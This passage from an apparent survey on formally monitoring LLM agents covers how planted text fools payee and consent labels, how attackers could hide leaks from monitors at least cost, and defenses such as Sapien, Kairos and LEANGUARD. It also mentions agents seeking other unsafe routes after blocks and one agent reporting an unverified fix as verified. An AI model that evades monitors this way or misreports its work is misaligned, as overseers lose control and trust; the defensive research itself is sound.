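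*Mine Locally, Verify Globally* (Kekatos, Bruto da Costa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar asymmetry in monitoring network traffic. Its rules check for a matching event within a time window. Losing one event mattered little when the window contained many other matches, but events in the wrong order created false matches. For one rule, merging records from 21 receivers without aligning their clocks raised the share of events with a match by 79.9 percentage points. These errors came from faults rather than attacks, and the false matches caused false alarms, whereas a false match in the consent rule hides a violation.

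A time limit on consent can force an attacker to produce more than one false consent. If consent expires after 24 hours and the assistant leaks data by email at hours 10, 20 and 60, one false consent can cover the first two emails, but the third needs another.

If the attacker needs only one email (k = 1), one missed leak works as well as one false consent, so both propositions need protection, not just "consent".

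Counting errors also treats them as equally hard to cause. If the operator can estimate the chance s that an attacker succeeds in changing a label, giving that change a weight of −ln s instead of 1 makes the path with the lowest total weight the one most likely to succeed. Suppose the chance is 5% for a false consent and 30% for a missed leak. Hiding two leaks one by one has a 0.3² = 9% chance of success, so it is more likely to work than a false consent. Hiding three has only a 2.7% chance, so a false consent is more likely to work. These calculations assume that the errors are independent. If the assistant leaks with the same sentence three times, the chance of hiding all three leaks stays close to 30%, and the k errors in the table may take no more effort than one.

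### When planted text counts as evidence

Kekatos and colleagues, in their study of AgentDojo and STAC, measured what one false label can do to a rule that depends on history. They describe two AgentDojo banking runs in which an agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the money goes to an account that appears in the transaction history. In the attacked run, the money goes to an account that appears only in an email from the attacker. The two runs contain the same three calls, so a rule about the type of call can't distinguish them. A rule about the recipient can:

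G ∀p (transfer(p) → O known_payee(p)).

A similar rule for office tasks allows emails only to addresses that have already appeared as contacts. These rules flagged fewer harmless runs than rules that flag every transfer or every outgoing email without approval, 24.0% instead of 44.0% in banking and 10.9% instead of 15.2% in office tasks. They also detected somewhat fewer successful attacks, 70.0% instead of 79.2% in banking and 39.2% instead of 42.5% in office tasks.

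"Known payee" has the same weakness as "consent". Its polarity is positive and the monitor remembers it, so one false label permits every later transfer to that account. To test this, the researchers took the successful attacks that the rules had flagged, planted one line of text in each recorded run to make the attacker's account or address look familiar, and ran the monitor again. The line reversed the verdict in 94.0% of 403 banking runs and 99.0% of 203 office runs.

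With the planted line, the rule that checks the payee's history detected only 24 of 576 successful banking attacks, or about 4%. The cruder rule, which flags transfers regardless of payee, would still detect 79.2%. Checking the history made the rule more precise on the original runs, but it also let the attacker evade detection by falsifying that history.

The obvious remedy is to accept only tool results as evidence. That would not have helped, because the planted text imitated a tool result and the office rule already ignored everything else. Kekatos and colleagues instead required the evidence to answer a lookup that the agent had issued:

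known_payee(p) ↔ O(lookup(t) ∧ X result(t, p)).

Here t identifies the lookup, so the formula accepts an account only if it appears in the answer to that lookup. The change cut the share of reversed verdicts to 0% in both settings without reducing detection. The monitor still flagged 6 of 25 harmless runs in banking and 5 of 46 in the office tasks.

| Banking rule | Successful attacks detected | Harmless runs flagged | Flagged attacks hidden by planted text |
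|---|---|---|---|
| Flag any transfer without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% | not applicable |
| Accept a payee seen in earlier text | 70.0% | 24.0% | 94.0% |
| Accept a payee only from the agent's own lookups | 70.0% | 24.0% | 0% |

On the original traces, the last two rules have the same detection rate and flag harmless runs at the same rate. They differ only when tested against an attacker who targets the monitor. A team that compared them on the original traces alone might choose the weaker rule because it is simpler to build.

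The 0% applies to one family of attacks. The planted line did not answer any lookup, so the stricter rule was bound to ignore it, and more runs of the same test would give the same result. Kekatos and colleagues note that the rule would not stop an attacker who can forge a matching lookup or take over the tool that answers it. Two of the four versions of the planted line they tried had no effect even on the weaker rule. They also replayed recorded runs, so no attacker could adapt to the stricter rule. The finding that this rule had no drawback on harmless runs is based on 71 runs.

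The researchers proposed three further safeguards: a contact should count as trusted only if it predates the session, an approval should name the exact payee and amount, and a new payee should need explicit confirmation. They could not test these because the benchmarks don't record the necessary fields.

Protecting messages on their way to the monitor does not stop false content from reaching the labeller. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* assumes that nobody tampers with those messages, and suggests ensuring this by adding a recipient identifier and a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from the content) to each one. These checks can show that the monitor received what the system recorded, but they also succeed when the system accurately records an email that contains a lie.

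In these tests, "known payee" was a fixed text pattern, and no language model judged anything. The figures therefore don't show how easily planted text could deceive a learned labeller, but the same remedy applies. If the labeller looks for consent anywhere in the trace, text that a stranger wrote in a calendar entry could count as the manager's permission. The operator can have code pass the labeller only the messages that the manager sent through an authenticated channel and the offers those messages answer. The stranger then can't supply the consent, though the labeller may still misread a reply from the manager such as "fine, go on".

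"Leak" is harder to protect in this way. The assistant writes the email that the classifier judges, so an attacker who influences the assistant may also influence the wording. Checking the source of the text would only confirm that the assistant wrote it, so the classifier itself has to be robust to wording chosen to fool it.

### What certified robustness would add

A team can test a classifier by attacking it, but a failed attack doesn't prove that a better one would fail too. Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof. For a classifier f, a text x and a set B(x) of altered versions of x, a certificate proves that

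f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B(x).

B(x) might contain every version of x with at most three words replaced. The certificate then covers all of them, including untested ones, but it proves only that the label stays the same. If the classifier mistakenly labels "fine, go on" as consent, a certificate would show only that it gives every version in B(x) that same label.

The calculation of the smallest evasion can combine certificates for single labels into one for the verdict. Suppose a method proves, for each correct label in the six-step trace, the minimum number of words an attacker must change to reverse it. The minimum is four for "leak" at step 6, two for "consent" at step 5, where the reply already resembles consent, and six for "consent" at every other step. If the calculation uses these numbers instead of counting each reversed label as 1, the smallest evasion is two words, so changing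 a single word cannot hide the violation. Raising the minimum for "leak" from four to 40 would not improve this guarantee, because it depends on the label that takes the fewest changes to reverse. A longer run adds more "consent" labels, any of which may take even fewer.

Adding up the costs is correct only if the labels depend on separate pieces of text. When the labeller reads the whole history for each label, one changed word can affect several labels at once. The operator can still get a valid guarantee by replacing the sum in the update with the larger of the two numbers:

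Dᵢ(q) = min { max(Dᵢ₋₁(q′), c(aᵢ, b)) }.

Suppose code fully protects the "consent" label from an attacker, who must change at least four words to reverse any one of three "leak" labels. If the labeller reads each email separately, the attacker must change at least 12 words to hide all three leaks. If it reads the whole history every time, the guaranteed minimum falls to four, because the same four changes might reverse all three labels.

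Every such guarantee needs a limit on what the attacker can change, since unlimited corruption could produce any trace of the same length. Ferguson and colleagues show that two corruptions can reproduce any swap of neighbouring steps, so a limit on corrupted steps can also cover steps in the wrong order. This works only if the limit allows changes to structural labels too, since a swap moves all the labels at a step.

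Exact certificates exist for a different threat, in which an attacker changes the labels of a classifier's training examples. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates the fewest training labels an attacker must flip to change a prediction. For one type of two-class classifier, the prediction depends on the sign of a sum with one term per training label, so flipping the labels with the largest contributions first gives the exact minimum. An operator who trains a labeller on examples from outsiders could use this result, but it doesn't cover changes to the email that the trained labeller reads.

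For free text, the hardest part is choosing B(x). It should contain every wording that reveals the same information, but nobody has a formal definition of that set. A limit on the number of changed words is easy to state, but it excludes some wordings that keep the meaning and includes some that change it. A certificate for small changes to the calendar entry's wording doesn't cover the paraphrase in the email to Northgate. Adding "not" to "I agree" reverses the meaning with one word, so a classifier that gave both versions the same label would count as robust under this definition even though it misjudged consent in one of them.

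There are also too many variants for a labeller to check one by one. A 40-word email with 20 possible substitutes for each word has about 79 million variants with up to three words changed, and roughly 10²² with up to ten. A certificate would therefore need a mathematical bound on the classifier's output that covers all of them together. That bound would still not cover new sentences, a different language, or a hint spread over several emails.

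The definition also assumes an original text that the attacker then alters. An assistant under an attacker's influence can write the email from scratch, so there may be no honest version to compare it with. Certificates are more realistic for propositions with few possible inputs. If users give consent by choosing one of five options on a form, the operator can check all five, but it can't list every email the assistant might write to Northgate.

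## Model checking with learned propositions

A monitor can report a leak only when it happens. Before deploying an assistant, its operator may want to know how likely a leak is in any run, including runs nobody has seen. The operator can use model checking to answer such questions from a description of everything the system can do.

Learned labels can enter that description in two ways. If the system acts on a classifier's output, the description must include how often the classifier makes each kind of error. If a model labels the description, for example by judging which steps of a workflow reveal private data, a wrong label on one step affects every run that passes through it.

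### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, deal with a classifier inside the system. Their example is a car approaching a stretch of pavement where there is a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. At every step a classifier labels what is there, and the controller treats the label as true. The method works as follows:

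1. Measure the classifier's confusion matrix C on test data. The entry C(y, x) is the probability that the classifier outputs y when the truth is x.
2. Fix the truth x, for example "pedestrian". For each state s of the car (its position and speed) and each label y, find the next state K(s, y) that the controller chooses.
3. Set the probability of moving from s to s′ to the sum of C(y, x) over all labels y with K(s, y) = s′.
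4. Give the result and an LTL formula to a probabilistic model checker such as PRISM or Storm, which computes the probability that a run satisfies the formula.

Step 3 produces a Markov chain, a set of states in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. For a rule such as "never reach a bad state", the checker computes the probability v(s) of reaching a bad state from each state s. This is 1 for the bad states and 0 for states that cannot lead to one. For the rest it solves the equations

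v(s) = Σ P(s, s′) × v(s′).

For other LTL formulas, the tool first combines the chain with an automaton for the formula and then solves equations of the same kind. The formula refers to the real pedestrian, not to the classifier's label, so the classifier's errors change how likely each run is but not which runs violate the formula.

In the example, the car must stop just before the pavement if there is a pedestrian and must not stop there otherwise. Each column of the matrix gives the probabilities of the three labels for one true state:

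| Label | Pedestrian present | Object present | Nothing present |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pedestrian" | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| "object" | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| "nothing" | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

Suppose there is a pedestrian and the car starts at its top speed of ten cells per step. It can lose only one unit of speed per step, so it has to slow down at all ten steps to stop in time. For the first nine steps, "pedestrian" and "object" both make it slow down. At the last step only "pedestrian" makes it stop. The probability of stopping is therefore

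(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.089.

The paper prints this as 0.895, with the decimal point misplaced. The classifier recognises a pedestrian two times out of three at a single look, but the car stops for a pedestrian only about one time in eleven. This can't be predicted from a single accuracy figure, because it depends on which wrong label the classifier gives. Labelling the pedestrian an object does no harm until the last step, but labelling the pedestrian "nothing" at any step leaves the car going too fast to stop.

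Badithela and colleagues also varied the classifier's recall and precision for pedestrians. With higher recall and lower precision, the car was more likely to stop for a pedestrian but more likely to stop unnecessarily. A designer who maximises either measure alone will therefore do badly on one of the two requirements.

### A leak within 50 steps

The same calculation works for an agent. Suppose an assistant attempts to send a leaking email with probability 2% at each step, and a monitor checks every email before it goes out but misses 10% of the leaks. The chain needs two states, "no leak yet" and "leaked". The probability of moving from the first to the second is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002 at each step, and the probability of a leak within 50 steps is

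1 − (1 − 0.002)⁵⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

This is the formula for errors that accumulate over a run, with the rate of attempts added.

The operator has to estimate the miss rate from a test, and a small test leaves the estimate very uncertain. If the monitor missed four of 30 test leaks, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 30%. The probability of a leak within 50 steps would then be between 4.9% and 26.0%. The operator only needs to compute the two ends of this range, because a higher miss rate can only make a leak more likely. If the monitor missed 40 of 400 test leaks, the range for the miss rate would narrow to between about 7% and 13%.

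The 2% is also an estimate. If the rate of attempts is between 1% and 4% and the miss rate is between 5% and 30%, the answer can range from 2.5% to 45%.

Intervals are harder to compute for larger systems. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal et al., 2023) studies an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates the plane's position and heading from camera images. Modelling the camera and the network in detail would be impractical, so the researchers replaced both with confusion matrices measured on 11,108 images. For example, the network correctly recognised a straight heading in 4,748 of 7,035 images, so the Markov chain gives a correct estimate a probability of 0.675 when the plane is heading straight. The model checker PRISM then computed the probability that the plane would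 leave the taxiway or turn too far. A typical calculation for 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

Păsăreanu and colleagues gave the raw counts to another tool, FACT, to get an interval for that probability. FACT treats the matrix entries as unknown. It could not handle more than four steps in two hours, and even for four steps they had to leave out every error that never occurred in the images. One such error, mistaking a negative heading angle for a positive one, occurred in none of 2,101 images, but its true rate could still be about one in 700. In the one case where they could compare, including such errors barely changed the interval.

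### Assumptions behind the number

The 9.5% is correct for the chain, but whether it holds for the assistant depends on how the monitor's errors are related, whether its error rate stays the same, and what the assistant does after the monitor blocks an email.

In these chains, the classifier's errors at different steps are independent. But a car that looks at the same pedestrian ten times will probably get similar labels. If all ten labels were always the same, the car would stop 67% of the time instead of 9%. In the agent example, suppose the monitor misses every leak attempt in one run out of ten and none in the others. About 64% of runs contain at least one attempt, so the probability of a leak is 6.4% instead of 9.5%.

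Correlation can also make a safeguard look better than it is. The taxiway system has an optional check that rejects an image if the network's internal activity matches a pattern associated with large errors in earlier tests. About 82% of the images passed. On those, the network's accuracy for the heading rose from 70% to 76%, and the computed probability of an accident fell. After a rejection the system takes another image, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. The chain treats rejections as independent, each with probability 17.9%, so it gives ten in a row almost no probability. In fog, however, the second image would probably be rejected for the same reason as the first.

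The error rates also come from one collection of test data, and Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the mix of images never changes. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) relaxes this assumption by modelling the network's errors separately for each environment condition. An operator could do the same for emails in different languages, but would need enough test leaks in each language. Badithela and colleagues also assume that the true value of a proposition stays fixed during a run. This is reasonable for an object on a pavement, but in a conversation each message can change what counts as a leak.

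For an agent, the most important assumption may be about what happens after a block. The two-state chain implies that the assistant carries on as if nothing had happened. With the same monitor and the same 2% rate of first attempts, other reactions give very different results:

| After the monitor blocks a leak | Probability of a leak within 50 steps |
|---|---|
| The assistant carries on as before | 9.5% |
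| The operator ends the run | 6.4% |
| The assistant tries again at every later step | 55.5% |

A designer can model such reactions by adding a "just blocked" state, but needs data on how the agent behaves in that state. Records of an agent that no monitor has blocked don't contain that data. Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-bench in which blocking up to 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings. One reason was that the agents found other unsafe routes after a block.

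The survey found only two systems that apply probabilistic model checking to language-model agents. ProbGuard fits a Markov chain to records of an agent's runs and warns when a violation becomes likely. AgentGuard learns its model while the agent is running, so it could in principle capture how the agent reacts to being blocked, once that reaction has occurred.

### Several readings of one recording

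Probabilistic model checkers can also help when a run is over and only the labels are uncertain. *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Video Understanding* (Choi, Goel and colleagues, 2024) presents NSVS-TL, a system that searches videos for scenes matching a temporal formula. A vision model scores each proposition in each frame. With two propositions, such as "school zone sign" and "children", a frame has four possible combinations of labels, and each becomes a state of a Markov chain. NSVS-TL computes the probability of each combination from the scores, and the model checker Storm computes the probability that the sequence of frames satisfies the formula.

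This is belief tracking with a general-purpose tool, and it also assumes that the labels are independent. The states are possible readings of one recording, so the result applies only to that run.

A calibration step first sets scores below one threshold to 0 and scores above another to 1, then converts the rest with a fitted curve. A confident mistake therefore enters the chain as a certainty, and the correct reading gets probability zero. An earlier system, described in *Specification-Driven Video Search via Foundation Models and Formal Verification* (2023), used separate validation data to measure how often the vision model was right at each level of confidence.

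The results depended heavily on the quality of the labels. Choi and colleagues ran the same logic with several vision models on driving videos from the Waymo dataset. For the pattern "A until B", the F1 score rose from 0.20 with the weakest model to 0.83 with the best. For a harder pattern on another dataset, it rose from 0.05 to 0.52. Given the same labels, the temporal logic scored higher than GPT-4 on patterns with several events. GPT-4's performance fell sharply on videos longer than about 1,000 seconds, while NSVS-TL's stayed steady up to 2,400 seconds.

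Labelling frames one at a time misses events that take several frames, such as a man falling off a horse. *RT-NeuS* (2026) gives each window of consecutive frames its own state, using a framework that *NeuS-QA* (2025) developed for answering questions about long videos. A monitor that labels emails one at a time can similarly miss a disclosure spread over several messages.

### Models with unknown labels

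Sometimes nobody can give a label or even a useful probability. Bruns and Godefroid showed in 1999 how to check a model with some of its labels missing. In the definition given by *Integrating Topological Proofs with Model Checking to Instrument Iterative Design* (2018), a partial Kripke structure is a graph of states in which each proposition is true, false or unknown at each state. A completion replaces every "unknown" with "true" or "false". The checker can return three results:

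- "True" means that the formula holds in every completion.
- "False" means that it fails in every completion.
- "Unknown" usually means that the result depends on the missing labels, though the checker sometimes returns it even when all completions agree.

If each proposition appears with only one polarity in the formula, two ordinary checks are enough. For the consent rule, the pessimistic check treats every unknown "leak" as true and every unknown "consent" as false. If the rule holds even then, the result is "true". The optimistic check does the reverse. If the rule still fails, the result is "false". Otherwise the result is "unknown".

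Suppose the assistant can send only five standard emails, and the labeller cannot decide whether the one that explains an absence is a leak. The pessimistic check fails if the assistant can send that email without consent, and the optimistic check passes if the other four are harmless. The failed check also produces a path that ends in the doubtful email. A reviewer then only has to decide whether that email is a leak, which determines whether every run of the model satisfies the property. *From model checking to a temporal proof for partial models* (2017) works through a similar case, where the result is "maybe" because one proposition is unknown in two states.

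*Probabilistic Model Checking of Incomplete Models* (2017) extends the idea to Markov chains. An operator could use this to combine measured error rates with labels that nobody has been able to assign. Easterbrook and Chechik's multi-valued models similarly retain disputed labels.

### Annotations written by a language model

Language models can also label a description of an agent's workflow before the agent runs. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) represents a workflow as a graph of steps with instructions in English. A language model annotates each step with preconditions, which must hold before the step, and postconditions, which the step should establish. Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, then checks that earlier steps establish every precondition. It rejects a workflow if, for example, a step reads a data field that no earlier step creates. These conditions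 are not temporal formulas, but they have the same weakness as learned propositions, since the proof is reliable only if the annotations are correct.

Wang and colleagues manually checked the annotations in the 12 workflows from their main experiments. Of the 1,460 annotations on 165 steps, 36 (2.47%) were wrong. Correcting them changed none of the 12 results.

An average workflow has about 122 annotations, so at that error rate three of them are wrong. If the errors were independent, only about one workflow in 20 would have no errors. A proof that uses this many learned labels therefore has to hold despite a few wrong ones, as these 12 results did.

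The evidence for a more general conclusion is weak because the relevant sample is the 12 results, not the 1,460 annotations. If corrections changed the result for 22% of such workflows, a sample of 12 would still show no change about one time in 20.

The direction of the errors weakens the evidence further. Of the 36 errors, 34 were overly permissive conditions, mostly preconditions. Tightening a precondition can only turn a pass into a failure, so it could not have changed the result for the six of 12 workflows that had already failed. The other two errors were in one of these failing workflows, which still failed after the correction because of other defects. The evidence on whether lenient annotations hide defects therefore comes mainly from the six workflows that passed. None of their results changed, but with only six workflows, the true rate of changed results could be as high as 39%.

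The workflows were also similar to each other, since Claude Opus 4.6 generated all of them for only two kinds of task, fixing software and answering questions about research papers. The annotations describe what an instruction requires, which is probably easier to judge than whether an email reveals an illness. The audit supports the conclusion that a small share of mostly lenient errors did not affect these 12 results, but not that a 2.47% labeling error rate is tolerable in general.

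Even with correct annotations, the proof would not guarantee the agent's behaviour, because it assumes that a language model can establish a step's postconditions whenever the preconditions hold. In one run of a workflow that had passed the check, the agent treated a software fix as verified although some tests were still failing.

On a set of hard programming tasks, agents solved 58.3% with workflows that passed the check and 43.5% with workflows that failed it. The check seems to select better workflows, but agents using them still failed more than 40% of the tasks. Wang and colleagues test the assumption afterwards on individual runs, partly with a language model as judge, so they again depend on learned labels at run time.

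### Workflow graphs with structural labels

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) avoids learned labels. The tool extracts a workflow graph from code written for any of four common agent frameworks. It labels each node with the node's kind, such as "tool", "language model" or "human", and the tools that node can call. To check a temporal rule, it pairs each node with the states of the rule's automaton and searches every pair reachable from the start. If it finds a violation, it reports the path that led there.

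A simpler check covers rules about prior approval. It deletes all human nodes from the graph and tests whether any path still leads to a sensitive tool. If none does, every path to that tool in the original graph passes through a human node.

Xavier and colleagues tested 15 rules on 18 small workflows they had built. The search found one path on which nobody reviewed a drafted email, which ten random runs of the same workflow had missed. If the search finds no violation, no run that follows the graph can break the rule. But a violation it finds may never occur in practice, because the graph may contain paths that the agent would never choose. The researchers did not measure how many false alarms this causes.

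Structural labels can be wrong too. In LangGraph, one of the four frameworks, the tool recognises a human node by the word "human" in its name. It would treat a node called "manager_approval" as a language model, which could cause a false alarm, and would presumably treat one called "humanize_tone" as a person, which could hide a missing approval. A developer can prevent both mistakes by marking human nodes explicitly.

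For the Northgate assistant, such a check could prove that every path to the email tool passes through the manager, but not that the manager knew what the email would reveal. Xavier and colleagues state that their tool does not verify the meaning of text.

### What a proof establishes

Suppose a model checker proves that a model of the assistant satisfies

G((send ∧ leak) → O consent),

where a classifier has assigned "leak" and "consent". The proof establishes that, on every path of the model, each outside message labelled "leak" has a step labelled "consent" at or before it. To conclude that the real assistant never leaks data without consent, the operator also needs two facts that the proof does not supply:

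- Every run of the real assistant corresponds to a path in the model.
- Every real leak has the label "leak", and every step labelled "consent" is real consent.

Because of the two propositions' polarities, extra "leak" labels and missing "consent" labels do not undermine the conclusion. But a missed leak or a false "consent" label can make the proof worthless for the real system, even though every step is valid. If the operator thinks there is a 5% chance that the labels contain either of these errors, the proof supports the conclusion with at least 95% confidence, and a more rigorous proof would not raise that figure.

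A probability computed from a Markov chain is conditional in the same way, because PRISM cannot verify that the rates are right or that the assistant behaves like the chain.

The model being checked may itself come from a language model. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark on which GPT-4o translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. Its output was valid in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2%. Newer language models may do better, but a checker will accept any valid model and prove statements about it, even if it doesn't describe the intended task.

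When an assistant writes free text, a model can't have a separate state for every possible email, so one state has to stand for many, such as all emails that explain an absence. Some of these emails mention an illness and others don't. If the operator labels the state "not a leak" because most of them are harmless, the proof will not cover the email to Northgate. Labeling the state "leak" whenever any of its emails could be one is safe, but the checker may then report violations for harmless emails too.

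## Limiting what a learned proposition can decide

In the example rule, one false "consent" permits every later email to anyone, because nothing else in the rule restricts those emails. A designer who can't make the labeller more accurate can still change the rule so that a wrong answer permits less. Some recent systems restrict what a model's answer can affect, while others replace the model's judgement with something code can track.

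### A model that can only restrict

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the file notes.md and email the summary to Alice. Code can check that the assistant reads that file first and sends one email, to Alice's address, but it can't check that the email is a faithful summary. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses code for the first kind of check and a model for the second. Before the agent starts, a language model writes a policy for that task from the user's request and the tools' documentation. That model is given no emails or web pages, so a stranger can't use them to plant instructions for it. The policy consists of a pattern of permitted tool calls, which Sapien turns into an automaton, and Python conditions on their arguments. Where code can't judge, a condition can put a yes-or-no question to a model, which is given only the texts it has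 to compare.

Let P stand for everything the fixed conditions permit and c for the model's "yes". Then

permit = P ∧ c.

If planted text in notes.md causes the model to answer "yes", the assistant can send Alice one email with any content, but it still can't email anyone else. A wrong "no" blocks a legitimate email. Because c has positive polarity in the permission, the permission is widest when the model answers "yes" to every question. An analyst can therefore find the worst case by replacing every check with "true", without knowing how often the model errs.

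Negation breaks this shortcut. Since the conditions are ordinary Python, a policy could ask whether the email contains anything that is missing from the document, and permit it if the answer is "no":

permit = P ∧ ¬c.

P still limits the damage, but a wrong "no" is now the dangerous error. An analyst who replaced every check with "true" would conclude that the policy blocks all email, and would miss the attack.

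A check inside a prohibition can do more harm. Suppose a fixed policy forbids all outside email, and a designer adds a model's judgement so that harmless messages can go out:

deny = send ∧ leak, so permit = ¬send ∨ ¬leak.

Whether a learned proposition restricts the assistant depends on the policy that would apply without it. Adding a condition with "and" narrows a permission, but here it narrows the prohibition, so if the model misses a leak, the assistant sends an email that the fixed policy would have stopped. "Leak" has the same effect in the example rule. That rule never blocks a message that "no outside message without consent" would allow, though it still restricts the assistant compared with having no rule.

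Tiffany and colleagues evaluated the worst case, in which the attacker already controls the agent. They asked whether the policy permits any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal, rather than planting attacks and counting how many worked. They assumed that every model check passes, and that if the user's request delegates part of the task to text the attacker controls, that part of the policy permits everything. They trusted only the model that writes the policy, and only while it works from text the attacker can't influence. An attack fails if the policy forbids a tool it needs, and succeeds if the policy permits the benchmark's own attack sequence or if an attacking agent finds another route. The researchers judged the remaining cases by hand.

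The evaluation uses AgentDojo and Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks across 32 applications. The baseline is a list of allowed tools that a model writes for each task.

| Test | Attacks | Ruled out by a tool list | Ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 per model | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, all tasks, one model | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 40 per model | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

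The Toolathlon attacks are harder to rule out because they misuse tools that the task needs, for example by changing a job candidate's rejection to a "strong hire" in a summary of interview feedback. With only 40 attacks, the true rate behind a measured 62.5% could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 76%, so some of the difference between models may be due to chance.

The evaluation behind these percentages assumes that the model checks stop nothing. On each benchmark, more than 80% of the attacks that got through depended on meaning, usually that of a file or message the agent wrote. The checks are meant to catch such attacks, but nobody has measured how many a working model would stop. The drawback is easier to see, since Sapien completed between one and five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than an agent without a policy. In one failure, a model check rejected a legitimate change to a rent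 payment because the user had called the payment a "standing order" and the bank's records listed it as a single payment.

### A model that can release

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, give the model the opposite role. Their agent runs in a virtual machine, and a monitor sees every file change and network request that leaves it. A fixed policy refuses an action that a rule forbids. It releases an action if the values that steer it, such as a recipient or a command, come from a trusted source and its data may go to that destination. It defers everything else to a language model, which decides in the light of the user's task. With F for "forbidden", V for "released by the policy" and c for the model's "yes",

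permit = ¬F ∧ (V ∨ c).

The model can't override a refusal, because F applies whatever c is. If the monitor can't parse the model's output, it counts the answer as a refusal.

Here too c is positive, so polarity doesn't distinguish the two designs. They differ in what remains when the model always gives the same answer:

| Design | Model always answers "no" | Model always answers "yes" |
|---|---|---|
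| Sapien | Only actions that need no check | Everything in P |
| Kairos | Only what the policy releases | Everything the policy does not forbid |

Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo. The agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks when a working model decided the deferred actions, but only 42.7% when that model was replaced with one that always answers "no". Attack success was about the same in both cases. With the working model it was 2.7%, compared with 47.0% for an undefended agent. Each configuration ran only once.

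The Kairos evaluation did not measure the case where the model always answers "yes". Its test policies contained no forbidding rules, because such rules would have encoded knowledge of the attacks. A model that approved everything would therefore have released everything, and attack success would presumably have returned to about 47%. Sapien's figures assume that the attacker has deceived every check, so the two sets of results don't show which system is safer in ordinary use. If an attacker deceives the model, Sapien's fixed policy still applies, whereas protection in Kairos depends on forbidding rules that the operator has to write.

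On a benchmark where an attacker rewrote each attack over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded against Kairos and 52.4% against an undefended agent. The successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a document, so the model mistook the document's instructions for the user's. The attacker could see only whether an attack had worked, and an attacker who knew the model's prompt might do better.

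Kairos can also delay a decision until there is more evidence. Suppose a web page tells a coding agent to install a script that runs at every commit. The policy neither releases nor forbids this change, so the monitor applies it to a temporary copy of the files and lets the agent continue. At the next commit, the script tries to send the user's private key to an outside address, which the policy forbids. The model can then use that attempt as evidence when it decides about the script. Delay can hinder the agent when later steps need the real result. On open-ended tasks under attack, agents completed 37.1% with Kairos and 55.5% without it.

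The model decides only deferred actions, so the email to Northgate might never reach it. The policy would probably release the email without deferring it. The manager named Northgate, so the recipient comes from a trusted source, and Kairos detects private data by searching for words from private files, none of which appear in the paraphrase.

### When a proposition has no value

Sometimes a labeller gives no answer because a record is malformed or a call times out. If the monitor then assumes "false", polarity determines whether that is cautious or careless. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write policies for their monitor, FORGE, in Datalog, a logic language in which any fact the program can't derive counts as false. Two of their rules have this form:

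- deny ← external send ∧ influenced by untrusted text ∧ carries a secret
- deny ← protected call ∧ ¬approved

Whether this convention fails open or closed depends on the rule. If the record that a file contains a secret is missing, the first rule doesn't apply, and a policy that allows whatever no rule denies will let the message out. If the approval is missing, the second rule blocks the call.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, keep "false" apart from "could not be evaluated". Their policies use the past-time operators "previous", "once" and "since", and a computer-checked proof shows that the program evaluates them correctly. The monitor admits a tool call only if

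(some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no evaluation error).

The example rule can be written as ¬leak ∨ O consent. If "leak" has no value and the monitor treats it as false, ¬leak is true and the email goes out. LEANGUARD's last condition blocks the email, even when consent is certain and Kleene's logic would therefore return "true". This makes the guarantee simpler but also blocks some harmless actions.

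On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, unguarded agents completed 72.7% of tasks. With LEANGUARD, they completed 68.9% when the monitor refused without explanation and 70.9% when it returned the broken rule and a hint. On DTap, a collection of attacks on agents in settings such as telecoms and medicine, success on harmless tasks fell much further, from 53.1% to 12.5%, while the success rate of attacks that instruct the agent directly fell from 57.9% to 5.9%.

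Little of that loss came from missing values. The operator's configuration let agents read records but authorised no writes. Agents completed 1,918 harmless tasks without LEANGUARD that they failed with it, and only 103 of these were first blocked by a failed evaluation. Half of the 1,918 were medical tasks that stopped when LEANGUARD refused to register the patient, and most of the others needed an unauthorised write. In telecoms, where harmless tasks rarely need writes, agents' success rate on them hardly changed (75.1% without LEANGUARD and 75.3% with it), while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Failing closed blocks many legitimate actions where the evidence is routinely absent, so an operator should arrange for those actions to produce the evidence before choosing to fail closed.

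It also does nothing about a confident wrong answer. LEANGUARD ties each confirmation to one action, its exact arguments and the details that the user saw, and accepts it only once. That would stop a single "yes" from covering every later email. But the proof starts from the confirmation record and does not cover how a conversation is converted into one. In the τ²-bench runs, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen, and when Sankar and colleagues audited suspicious runs, they found that it had generated some confirmations wrongly.

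### Following the data

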